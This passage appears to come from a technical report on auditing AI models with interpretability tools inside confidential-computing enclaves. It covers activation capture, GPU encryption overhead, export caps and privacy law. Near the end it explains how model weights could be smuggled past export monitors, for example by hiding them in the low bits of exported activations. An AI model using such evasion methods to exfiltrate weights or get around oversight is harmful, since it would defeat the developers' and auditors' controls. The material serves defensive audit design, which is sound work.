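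Other tools capture more. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents another vLLM-based tool, which has 34 capture points. Lin claims over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the post's own demonstration is only about seven times faster. Extra capture points also produce more data. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that, on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, DMI-Lib's broad setting recorded about 13 times as many numbers per token as the residual stream alone.

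vLLM itself can save residual-stream activations from version 0.18.0 onwards, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. The feature covers prompts but not replies, and it runs on only one machine. The first version also makes the server wait while it writes to disk. The activations go into a file because they are too large to send back with the reply. Four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model produce 268 megabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. vLLM-Lens does send activations back with the reply, which suits probes but would be awkward for the billions of tokens in an SAE's training data.

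### Storing activations or computing them again

Goodfire and Lieberum et al. stored their activations before training, which usually takes less compute if there is enough disk space. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, instead computed them as they were needed. The activations would have taken up 4,096 times as much space as the text, more than the available disks could store and read quickly enough.

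Stored activations are also a security burden in an audit because they contain detailed information about a private model. Someone has to control access to tens of terabytes of data and delete it when the audit ends. Computing activations as needed avoids keeping a large dataset secure, but the model has to run again for every new training run.

The SAE also needs memory to train while the model is running. According to PyTorch's *TorchSpec*, the weights of Kimi K2.5 leave only about 8 gigabytes free on each of eight H100s. An SAE with 57,344 features takes about 13 gigabytes during training, so it wouldn't fit on any one of them. On H200s, which have more memory, the weights leave about 69 gigabytes free on each. TorchSpec avoids the problem by sending activations over a fast network to a second group of GPUs, without writing them to disk.

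The PyTorch team used this method to train a draft model, a small model that speeds up a large one by guessing its next tokens. Training on 6 billion tokens took 1,500 H200-hours. Storing four vectors per token would have taken about 340 terabytes of disk space. The same method should work for training an SAE, but the secure environment would need a second set of GPUs and a fast connection between the two sets.

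Labelling the features after training also requires activations. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes searching stored activations from 100 million tokens to do this. Without stored activations, an auditor of Kimi K2 Thinking would have to run the model again, which takes about two hours on one eight-GPU machine at Goodfire's speed.

### Shuffling

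Anthropic shuffles activations before training so that its SAEs don't learn patterns that come only from the order of the text. Shuffling was trivial while all the data fit on one GPU. When the data outgrew it, the team split the work among several jobs, each of which read the whole dataset and wrote its share of the shuffled result. This took hours at first and later days. By the team's 2023 paper on a one-layer model, the data had grown to 100 terabytes.

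The solution was to shuffle in several passes. In the first pass, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it across, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together hold the first hundredth of the final dataset, though not yet in its final order. If that hundredth fits in one machine's memory, the machine shuffles it into its final order; otherwise, the hundredth goes through another pass. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for a petabyte. The 43 terabytes from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would take three, and each pass reads and rewrites the whole dataset.

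A researcher who doesn't store the activations can't shuffle them all, but a mixing buffer comes fairly close. Llama Scope fills a buffer with activations, shuffles them, trains the SAE on half, then refills the empty half and shuffles everything again. *Breaking the Block* (2025) uses the same scheme. Mixing buffers are now standard in training libraries. SAELens provides a function called `mixing_buffer`, and OpenMOSS's Llamascopium has an optional shuffling buffer.

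*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a buffer of a million tokens gives a reasonably uniform shuffle. If a 2,000-token document is in such a buffer and the SAE trains on batches of 4,096 tokens, an average batch contains about eight tokens from the document. Without shuffling, the document could make up about half a batch.

SAEs may not need even this much shuffling. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an informal post on one-layer models, three SAEs trained without shuffling seemed to do better than those trained with it. That is too little evidence to rely on for a large model, and a million-token buffer is small enough that an auditor has little reason to leave it out.

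### Replaying a small dataset

As a compromise, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, suggest storing a small set of activations and training on it repeatedly. They trained SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, keeping the total amount of training fixed while varying the number of distinct activations. They measured quality mainly by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

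The quality of the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rose quickly as more activations were stored, then levelled off. In a training run of 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats, an SAE with 16,000 features needed only 20 million different activations, each used 64 times. This reduced storage from 10.5 terabytes to 164 gigabytes. An SAE with 128,000 features needed 160 million, which still reduced storage by a factor of eight. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. For all but the largest SAEs, it stayed the same when training was twice as long.

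If the result carried over to Kimi K2 Thinking, an SAE with 57,344 features would need about 80 million different activations. These would take up 1.1 terabytes, and one eight-GPU machine could capture them in about an hour and a half. The table compares the options for an auditor who trains five such SAEs one after another, assuming Goodfire's capture speed.

| Approach | Disk space | Capture time for five SAEs | Examples of a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens |
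|---|---|---|---|
| Store three billion activations | 43 TB | 480 GPU-hours | 300 |
| Compute them again for each SAE | none | 2,400 GPU-hours | 300 |
| Store 80 million and replay them | 1.1 TB | 13 GPU-hours | 8 |

The last row is an extrapolation. Koriagin and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, trained only one SAE per setting in their main experiment and didn't measure running times.

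An SAE trained by replay also can't learn a concept that is missing from the stored set. If each token has a probability p of containing the concept, the chance that the concept is missing from U tokens is roughly (1 − p)ᵁ. For a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, a set of 80 million tokens has a 45% chance of not containing it, while a set of three billion would contain about 30 examples. Explained variance is an average over all activations, so it would hardly change if the SAE missed something this rare. Replay may therefore be good enough for a general picture of a model but not for finding a hidden trigger, unless the auditor already has a suspicion and can add relevant text to the stored set.

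## What encrypted hardware does to the workload

The figures so far assume ordinary machines. In an enclave, the GPU calculates about as fast, but data, commands and results take longer to move between it and the CPU. The slowdown therefore depends on how often a method requires the two to communicate.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, multiplied large matrices on a B300, a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. With confidential computing switched on, the chip reached 99.8% of its normal speed because it doesn't encrypt anything while it calculates. According to Yin and Wang, the hardware blocks outsiders from the GPU's own memory instead of encrypting the contents. Anything that leaves the GPU does need encryption, including all traffic on the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU, since whoever controls the machine could otherwise read it on the way.

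### The bounce buffer

A GPU normally reads and writes main memory directly. It can't do this with the private memory of an enclave, so the two sides exchange data through a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that both can reach. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, describe the steps for data on its way to the GPU. Captured activations take the same route in reverse:

1. The GPU encrypts the activations with a key that it shares with the enclave.
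2. It writes the encrypted copy to the bounce buffer.
3. The CPU decrypts the copy and puts the result in the enclave's private memory.

Both sides also keep a counter that goes up by one with each transfer and forms part of the encryption, so an attacker can't record a message and send it again.

The CPU does its share of this work in software. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that only about one CPU core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU, however many threads the program uses. This limits how fast large amounts of data can move.

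Small exchanges between the CPU and GPU are also slower, because the CPU's commands have to cross the protected link too. Verma and Drean (2026) report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that launching one kernel on a B300 took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. A program can normally do other work while data is being copied, but under encryption it often has to wait for the copy to finish, even if the copy contains only a single token.

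### Pour Demain's test of vLLM-Lens

Pour Demain, a Brussels AI policy think tank, ran vLLM-Lens in an enclave to see whether audits of this kind are practical. It used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. The results come from *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post by Tinfoil. Tinfoil sells confidential computing and supplied the platform for the test, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

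With the plugin attached, encryption made the runs take 33–38% longer, compared with about 5–11% for ordinary inference. McCann-Sayles and Verma suspected that the cause was eager mode, since vLLM-Lens has to switch off CUDA graphs for its hooks to run. To check this, they report a control run of vLLM in eager mode without the plugin:

| Configuration | Time without encryption | Time with encryption | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
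|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| vLLM-Lens (eager mode) | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Eager mode alone accounts for 33 of the 38 percentage points, which leaves about five for the plugin. The post attributes the whole 33–38% range to GLM-5.1 but lists that model's percentages separately, so the timings seem to come from a second, unnamed model. The post gives no control result for GLM-5.1.

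In the same timings, eager mode slowed the run much more than encryption did. Switching off CUDA graphs made the run 3.6 times as long before any encryption, and adding the plugin and encryption brought this to 4.9 times. An auditor who wants to save time should probably look first for a tool that works with CUDA graphs, since that would reduce both slowdowns. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest that vLLM could run only the hooked layers in eager mode, but they leave this to future work.

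Other measurements mostly support their explanation. Asad and Grunseid simulated generating a token on a B200, with 181 kernel launches per step. Encryption made each step 2.4 times as long in eager mode, but only 4% longer when a single CUDA graph contained the whole step. Verma and Drean found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's overhead.

Yin and Wang disagree, because eager mode slowed encrypted and unencrypted runs equally in their tests on a B300. They traced nearly all the slowdown in their own vLLM runs to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU, each taking 44 times as long as usual. They ran most of their B300 tests only once, so the control run on the H200s is better evidence for vLLM-Lens. In both explanations, the slowdown comes from frequent small exchanges between the CPU and the GPU.

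Tools that capture inside a CUDA graph may not keep their low overhead in an enclave. DMI-Lib, for example, relies on the CPU to copy data out of a buffer in the background, and such copies can block the program under encryption. Yin and Wang partly solved a similar problem in vLLM by moving the waiting to a separate thread.

### Reading during generation and reading existing text

Pour Demain's H200s belong to NVIDIA's older Hopper generation, and the overhead may be larger on Blackwell. Verma and Drean found that encryption made kernel launches 3.5 times slower on a B300 but only about twice as slow on an H200. Even with CUDA graphs, encryption made Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s take 118% longer per generated token when vLLM served a single short request. With 32 long requests at once, the slowdown fell to 49% because each exchange with the CPU served more tokens.

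NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports much lower throughput losses, of 1% to 7.5%, for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on B300s. Much of the difference probably comes from software. NVIDIA used a version of SGLang that moves the blocking copies to a separate thread, whereas Verma and Drean used vLLM without such changes. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34–39% with unmodified SGLang and typically around 1% with a patched version, although on a different model. An auditor's overhead may therefore depend as much on which inference server the tool supports as on the GPU.

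Capturing activations for an SAE should slow down less, because it uses prefill and each kernel launch handles thousands of tokens. At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens a second, a chunk of 8,000 tokens takes about 0.57 seconds. If the chunk needed 2,000 kernel launches, each 19 microseconds slower than usual, they would add less than 0.04 seconds, or about 7%. The slowdown could be smaller, since the GPU can work on one kernel while the CPU launches the next.

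Splitting the model over several GPUs adds to this overhead. On Blackwell, the GPUs encrypt the NVLink traffic between them, and prefill generates a lot of it. Asad and Grunseid ran a model on eight B200s with prompts of 1,024 tokens. Encryption reduced throughput by 14% when the replies had 256 tokens, but by only 1% when they had 2,048 and prefill made up less of the work. An auditor who plans 480 GPU-hours for a one-layer capture might reasonably allow 10 to 20% more, or about 530 to 580 hours.

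Hopper GPUs don't encrypt NVLink traffic, which avoids the extra work. The system instead reserves the whole group of connected GPUs for one customer. Unencrypted connections may be acceptable for a test with an open model like GLM-5.1, but a developer worried about physical attacks on the machine might not accept them for private weights.

### How much data the link can carry

In Verma and Drean's measurements from June 2026, transfers from pinned memory to a B300, normally the fastest path, slowed from 55.7 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11. Transfers from ordinary memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0, so the usual advice to use pinned memory no longer held.

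Other teams found similar limits, including in the direction that activations travel during capture:

| Source | GPU | Direction | Unencrypted, GB/s | Encrypted, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | H100 | CPU to GPU | 55.3 | 5.8 |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | CPU to GPU | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Yin and Wang | H200 | GPU to CPU | 55.1 | 10.4 |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPU to CPU | 57.4 | 12.1 |
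| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | GPU to CPU | not given | 10.7 |

Only Tan and colleagues' paper is peer-reviewed. The others are preprints or blog posts by people at companies that sell confidential computing. These companies would presumably prefer to report small losses, but they all found large ones here.

A single GPU's encrypted link can carry 10 to 12 gigabytes a second. Whether that is enough for an auditor depends on how many layers of activations they need. At 14,000 tokens a second, one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking produces 0.2 gigabytes of activations a second, about 2% of the link's capacity. All 61 layers produce about 12 gigabytes a second, which would fill the link.

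This comparison combines measurements from different hardware. Goodfire's speed comes from an ordinary machine, and an enclave would probably process somewhat fewer tokens per second and so produce less data. Tinfoil's range of 4 to 11 gigabytes a second is for transfers to the GPU, whereas capture moves data off it.

The GPUs can also share the load. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU has a complete copy of the residual stream, so each of the eight could send seven or eight layers. Each link would then carry about 1.5 gigabytes a second. Current tools may need changes, because vLLM-Lens takes activations from just one GPU. Another option is to copy from several processes at once, which let Yin and Wang reach 40 gigabytes a second on a single B300.

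If the link does fill up, the model may slow down because its own small data transfers have to queue behind the activations. Yin and Wang saw a similar effect when a server moved stored attention data back to the GPU while handling requests. The wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

Transfer speed also depends on the size of each copy. Asad and Grunseid measured 9.6 gigabytes a second for transfers of 64 megabytes but only 0.13 for transfers of 4 kilobytes. A single activation from Kimi K2 Thinking is 14 kilobytes, so copying activations one at a time would be very slow. One layer's activations for 8,000 tokens total 115 megabytes, enough for full speed.

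Goodfire's pipeline already collects activations in large blocks and copies them from a separate thread, so it should suit an enclave fairly well, though its use of pinned memory might need to change. Tuning it could take time because, according to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's tools for timing and profiling individual kernels.

### Training and memory

Training an SAE from stored activations sends them over the link again, this time to the GPU. By the earlier formula, an H100 at half its peak speed can train an SAE with 57,344 features on about 100,000 activations a second. That requires 1.5 gigabytes a second, well within the encrypted limit. An SAE with 16,384 features needs less computation per activation, so the GPU would read about 5 gigabytes a second. That is close to the encrypted transfer speed Tan and colleagues measured on an H100, so the link could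 become the bottleneck. Training several small SAEs on each batch would avoid this.

The published training figures are for language models, so they are more relevant to activation oracles. Verma and Drean found that, on machines with eight GPUs, encryption reduced training throughput by 18% and 21% when they trained all of a model's weights, and by about 30% and 32% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less calculation per step but needs much of the same communication.

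A loss of 18–32% in throughput means that training takes 22–48% longer. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model, which took 90 H200-hours, would take roughly 110 to 133 hours. Asad and Grunseid measured only 11–13% extra time on eight B200s at 16-bit precision, and 24% for a model trained mostly at 8 bits. These measurements come from different models and training software, so it is hard to say which estimate would apply to an auditor.

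Using fewer GPUs to save money can reduce throughput much more in an enclave than outside one. If the weights don't fit in GPU memory, the server has to keep some in main memory and encrypt them each time it sends them to the GPU. Tan and colleagues ran a 66-billion-parameter model this way on one H100, and encryption reduced its throughput by up to 88%. Their software, PipeLLM, predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts it in advance, which kept the loss below 20% across their tests.

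Switching between models causes a similar problem. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped language models in and out of an H100 and found throughput was 45–70% higher without encryption. An auditor comparing two versions of a model would do better to finish all the work on one before loading the other.

### Models that need several servers

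NVIDIA's confidential mode supports up to eight connected GPUs, which is enough for many large models. The cloud provider Vultr reports that GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, takes up about 89 gibibytes on each of eight GPUs at 8-bit precision. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a model with two trillion parameters at one byte each would just about fit, with little room for anything else.

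A model too large for one server has to run on several, and the connection between them becomes a problem. Servers built for AI normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. Data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU, with a bounce buffer at both ends.

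How much this matters depends on how the operator divides the model. If the first server runs the first half of the layers and the second runs the rest, only one activation per token has to pass between them. For a model as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking, that is 0.2 gigabytes a second at Goodfire's speed, the same as a one-layer capture. With tensor parallelism, the servers would have to combine their results twice in every layer, sending at least 24 gigabytes a second in each direction for 61 layers. Dividing the model by layers therefore looks feasible, although Asad and Grunseid did not test any setup with more than one server.

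Some faster commercial layouts would be harder to reproduce. DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes running GLM-5.2 on three servers with eight B300s each, where some GPUs handle only prefill and others only decode. The prefill GPUs have to pass large amounts of stored attention data to the decode GPUs, usually over RDMA. An auditor with several servers doesn't need this transfer to capture activations for an SAE, because each server can run a complete copy of the model, if it fits, on its own share of the text.

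### TEE-I/O

The planned solution is TEE-I/O, also known by the name of its main standard, TDISP. The enclave would check the GPU's identity and admit it as a trusted device. The GPU could then read and write the enclave's memory directly, while hardware encrypted the data on the link. This would eliminate the bounce buffer and the CPU's software encryption. If the network card supported the standard too, GPUDirect RDMA could also work between servers.

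TEE-I/O needs support from the processor, the GPU, the drivers and the operating system. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system, and Verma and Drean were still waiting for support in Linux.

TEE-I/O should remove most of the limit on bulk transfers, which would help with all-layer captures and models that need several servers. Its effect on vLLM-Lens in eager mode is less clear. Verma and Drean expect most of the remaining overhead to disappear along with the bounce buffer, but Asad and Grunseid trace the slow kernel launches to a separate encrypted channel that carries commands to a control processor on the GPU. If Asad and Grunseid are right, launches may stay slow even with TEE-I/O, and interpretability tools would still need to support CUDA graphs.

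## Limits on what activation data may leave

An auditor who can capture activations inside a secure environment may not be allowed to take a copy out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 ICML paper, claims that developers will not give outsiders any access to a model's internal computations because this could expose trade secrets. That may be too strong as a general claim, but when Google DeepMind opened a private model to outside evaluators in an enclave, only aggregate benchmark scores left the enclave.

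### What activations give away

The number of values in an activation equals the model's width, so a single activation reveals the width. A capture from every layer also reveals the depth. Anyone can look up both for an open-weight model such as Kimi K2 Thinking, but developers of closed models usually keep them secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the number. They also recovered the entire final layer of two smaller OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder.

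Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of production language models without seeing any activations, using only the scores that the interface returned for possible next tokens. Someone with exported activations would have much more to work with. With activations from before and after a layer, an outsider could train a network to approximate what the layer computes. Researchers already train transcoders to do this for MLP layers, although they do it to understand a model, not to copy it.

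Activations could also help a competitor with distillation, or training one model to imitate another. In *TinyBERT* (2020), Jiao, Yin and colleagues trained a small model to match the internal states of Google's BERT as well as its outputs. The small model was 7.5 times smaller than BERT and kept more than 96% of its score on a standard set of language tests. But BERT has only about 110 million parameters, and competitors can also distil a model from its text output alone, so it is hard to say how much activations would add for a current model.

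Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list "capability reconstruction" as a separate risk from model theft in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British security think tank, after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. They find that the risks of outside access remain poorly mapped, so developers restrict access out of caution and evaluators lack the information they need.

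Activations can disclose the text that produced them. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues tested this on embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. With access to the model that produced the vectors, they recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. They also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

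In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different texts will almost never produce identical activations in a language model. They also reconstructed exact inputs from activations in their experiments. Their method requires a copy of the model, so recovering the text would be harder for a thief who had only the activations, but the developer always has the model and could do it.

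If an auditor runs real user conversations through a model, the activations are roughly as private as the conversations. Activations left on a developer's disks could also reveal the auditor's confidential test questions. Hiding these questions from the company took some effort in the Google DeepMind trial.

### Bandwidth limits against weight theft

A thief who breaks into a developer's systems still has to get the weights out, and weights are large. The time this takes depends on their size and the speed of the connection:

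seconds = bytes × 8 / bits per second

Moonshot AI's published files for Kimi K2 Thinking total about 594 gigabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy that much data in 79 minutes. At a thousandth of that speed, it would take 55 days, which would give the developer much more time to notice.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between the systems that hold the weights and the outside world. It lists this among the measures that were needed against the most capable attackers but still required development at the time. The study defines five security levels. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, it strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which are meant to withstand attackers such as nation states.

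Anthropic introduced similar limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. The company eventually wants the limits to be so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken through most other defences. It says it may one day have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

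Anthropic called these controls preliminary and experimental, and gave no figure for the limit. It also called them preliminary in its web announcement, but that dates from the same launch and may not describe the current controls. The policy behind ASL-3 has changed since then, reaching version 3.3 in May 2026.

ASL-3 excludes two threats that matter for audits: attacks by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and attacks by insiders who can obtain access to systems that process the weights. An outside auditor with deep access would be in a similar position to these insiders. Bandwidth limits help here because they apply to everyone, including people with legitimate access. Anthropic also expects partners who host its models to have equivalent security, including audit logs and code review by more than one person. A facility that hosted Claude for an audit would presumably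 need the same.

A rate limit only slows the theft of model weights. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a forum post, considers capping the total amount of data that a developer's servers may ever send out. If the cap is smaller than the weights, an attacker can't take all of them even with full control of the servers. But servers for paying customers have to send out a lot of text, which over a long enough period could exceed the size of the model.

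An audit environment has no customers, so the operator could set a much lower limit on total exports, such as 10 gigabytes for the entire audit. This would be less than 2% of the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's weights, but enough for almost any report and even for about 700,000 activations from one layer, far more than a typical probe needs. Exporting the three billion activations for an SAE would require over 4,000 times as much data.

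### Activations compared with weights

Goodfire's one-layer activation capture is 33 terabytes, about 56 times the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's compressed weights. A cap on outbound data that stops the weights from leaving therefore also stops the capture.

The table shows how long different exports would take at full speed on two ordinary connections, and under a cap of about 19 kilobytes a second, which is low enough that exporting the weights would take a year. All the figures are calculated from the sizes given earlier.

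| Data | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 14 KB | under a second | under a second | under a second |
| 500 activations for training a probe | 7 MB | under a second | under a second | 6 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking's weights | 594 GB | 79 minutes | 8 minutes | 1 year |
| 80 million activations, for replay | 1.1 TB | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes | 1.9 years |
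| Goodfire's one-layer capture | 33 TB | 3 days | 7 hours | 56 years |
| All activations stored for Gemma Scope 2 | 110 PB | 28 years | 2.8 years | 185,000 years |

The cap would hardly affect an audit that exports only text. The environment could send out about 4,700 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token, but only one single-layer activation.

Without a cap, a single layer's data could be sent over the network in three days, which is less time than it takes to arrange an audit. The data would also fit on two 20-terabyte hard drives that the auditor could carry out of the building, so only policy limits its export. For a collection as large as Gemma Scope 2's, physical limits and price matter too, since 110 petabytes would take years to send or fill about 5,500 such drives.

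Activations take up less space relative to weights as models get larger, because weights grow faster than width. Three billion activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B would take up more than 1,000 times as much space as its weights at two bytes per number, compared with 72 times for Kimi K2 Thinking before compression. For an imaginary model with ten trillion parameters at one byte each and three times Kimi's width, the ratio would still be about 13. An auditor also can't get around the cap by storing and replaying a small set of activations, at least for Kimi K2 Thinking, because even the 80 million that might be enough take up nearly twice as much space as the weights.

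A developer could in principle exempt activations from its export limits, but someone could then hide the model's weights in the exported file. The weights would take up less than 2% of a 33-terabyte export, and weights and activations both look like long lists of arbitrary numbers to a person or a traffic monitor. The operator could probably catch such a substitution by rerunning the model on a random sample of the text and comparing the results with the file.

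Comparing activations between runs would be less reliable at catching more carefully hidden data. The same text can produce slightly different activations from one run to the next, depending on how the server groups requests, so the comparison would have to tolerate small differences. An attacker could hide data in changes that small. Changing a single bit in each number would make room for 2.7 terabytes, over four times the size of the weights.

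### Small secrets

Bandwidth limits don't protect small secrets. A model's width and depth fit in a few bytes, and the length of a linear probe is enough to reveal the width. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. A later RAND report makes a similar point about algorithmic insights, meaning what a developer has learned about building and training models. Unlike weights, these can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

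An auditor who works with activations inside the environment will usually learn the architecture, because the code depends on the number of layers. The developer can rely on a non-disclosure agreement, or try to hide the architecture behind an interface that accepts requests such as "the layer halfway through the model". Trask and colleagues list software that masks the architecture and support for larger clusters among the next steps for their enclaves.

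### The governed egress pipeline

Because an export can be dangerous without being large, a secure environment also needs some control over what the data contain. This is the purpose of the "governed egress pipeline" in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. It is one of three parts of the proposed design:

1. The model runs on confidential-computing hardware.
2. A standard interface lets the evaluator request certain signals from inside the model without seeing the raw parameters.
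3. Whatever leaves the environment goes through the egress pipeline, which should limit how much of the model someone could extract from it.

Under this design, the evaluator gets analytical signals and the parameters stay inside the secure environment. The pipeline has to limit what these signals reveal about the model, which is harder than limiting the number of bytes. Each signal might be harmless alone, but several thousand together could be enough to reconstruct part of a layer. A useful limit would probably have to cover the whole audit, and perhaps several audits of the same model if the evaluators could share their results.

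Limiting extraction also conflicts with finding problems. An SAE is meant to capture as much as possible of the model's internal structure, which is what the developer wants to protect. If the pipeline exported enough activations to train a good SAE, it would be hard to argue that it limited extraction much. This kind of design seems better suited to narrower questions, such as whether a model conceals a capability or whether its developer has really removed some hazardous knowledge. The paper names both as problems that black-box testing can't detect reliably.

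According to the paper, the hardware is ready for production, but the software that evaluators would need is not. The paper describes a concrete design for the interface for internal signals, which someone still has to build and test. It analyses the threats formally and offers three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties. It also suggests starting with a small pilot facility. Until someone builds one, it is hard to know whether the limits would stop a determined attacker or mainly hinder honest evaluators.

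Pour Demain's architecture has similar parts. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it restricts and monitors exports while letting the auditor capture activations, steer the model, compute input gradients and see which experts process each token. The test on GLM-5.1 also demonstrated the access-control layer. Because GLM-5.1 is open-weight, the test shows that the controls can run but not that a developer would accept them for a private model.

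*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute could each approve or reject every computation. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, arranged the trial. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied the biology questions and the code. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in the enclave. Neither side had much reason to refuse anything, because the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were also public.

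Approving every computation is feasible for a benchmark, where the code is short and does one thing. But interpretability research involves trial and error, and an auditor might change the code dozens of times a day. Trask and colleagues already identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck for enclave evaluations, ahead of hardware slowdowns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

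### Output checking for health and census data

Statistical agencies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Britain's Office for National Statistics and the US Census Bureau let approved researchers analyse confidential individual records in secure facilities, but don't let them download the records. To take out a result, such as a table or chart, researchers submit it to staff, who check that it doesn't reveal anything about a particular person.

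Many of the checks follow simple rules, such as the common requirement that every number in a table describe a minimum number of people, often around ten. Staff also look for results that would reveal information about a person when combined. If one table gives the average income of 20 doctors in a town and another gives the average for 19 of them, anyone can work out what the remaining doctor earns.

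Some interpretability results resemble statistical tables. A steering vector computed as the difference between two averages reveals little about any single text, as long as each average covers enough texts. A linear probe consists of regression coefficients, which statistical agencies generally treat as low-risk when they come from enough records. A reviewer could also read a list of suspicious passages or a chart of probe scores in a few minutes.

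Raw activations are more like individual records, which these facilities never release. Each activation describes one token in one text, without averaging across tokens to obscure it. Deleting names from the text before capturing activations would help with privacy, but the activations would still contain information about the model.

The amount of data rules out manual checking in any case. Goodfire's capture contains about 21 trillion numbers. A reviewer who looked at one per second without a break would need roughly 680,000 years, and could not interpret the numbers by looking at them. Software could check the file's size and format and recompute a sample. It could not apply a rule like the minimum of ten people, because researchers have not established how many activations someone can release before the model is at risk.

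Health and census facilities also differ from audits in who checks the exports. Their staff are supposed to protect the people in the data and usually have no stake in the findings. If a developer checks an auditor's exports, the reviewer works for the company under investigation. Developers have a legitimate interest in checking for trade secrets, but a reviewer could also cite trade secrets to hold back an embarrassing result. An independent operator or a written list of permitted outputs, agreed before the audit begins, would reduce this risk.

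### Privacy and export law

European privacy law applies to information in any form about a person whom someone could reasonably identify. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on activations specifically. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on the related question of whether AI models themselves contain personal data. It concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Since researchers have recovered exact text from activations, regulators would probably treat the activations from a user's message as personal data if the message contained any.

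Whether activations are personal data may depend on who holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify the people. A developer has the model and can probably recover the text from the activations, so it would have to treat them as personal data. An auditor who took away the activations without the model could argue that they were anonymous. That argument looks risky after Morris and colleagues' results, and weaker still for an open-weight model, which the auditor could download.

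An amendment to California's privacy law, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This wording could plausibly cover stored activations, although the legislature was mainly concerned with the models.

Auditors can avoid many privacy problems by using synthetic text, or public text with personal details removed. This works for most SAEs and probes, but an auditor who wants to know how a model behaved in real conversations needs the users' permission or some other legal basis. Privacy law still applies to activations kept inside the secure environment, though keeping them there makes it easier to control access and to delete the data afterwards.

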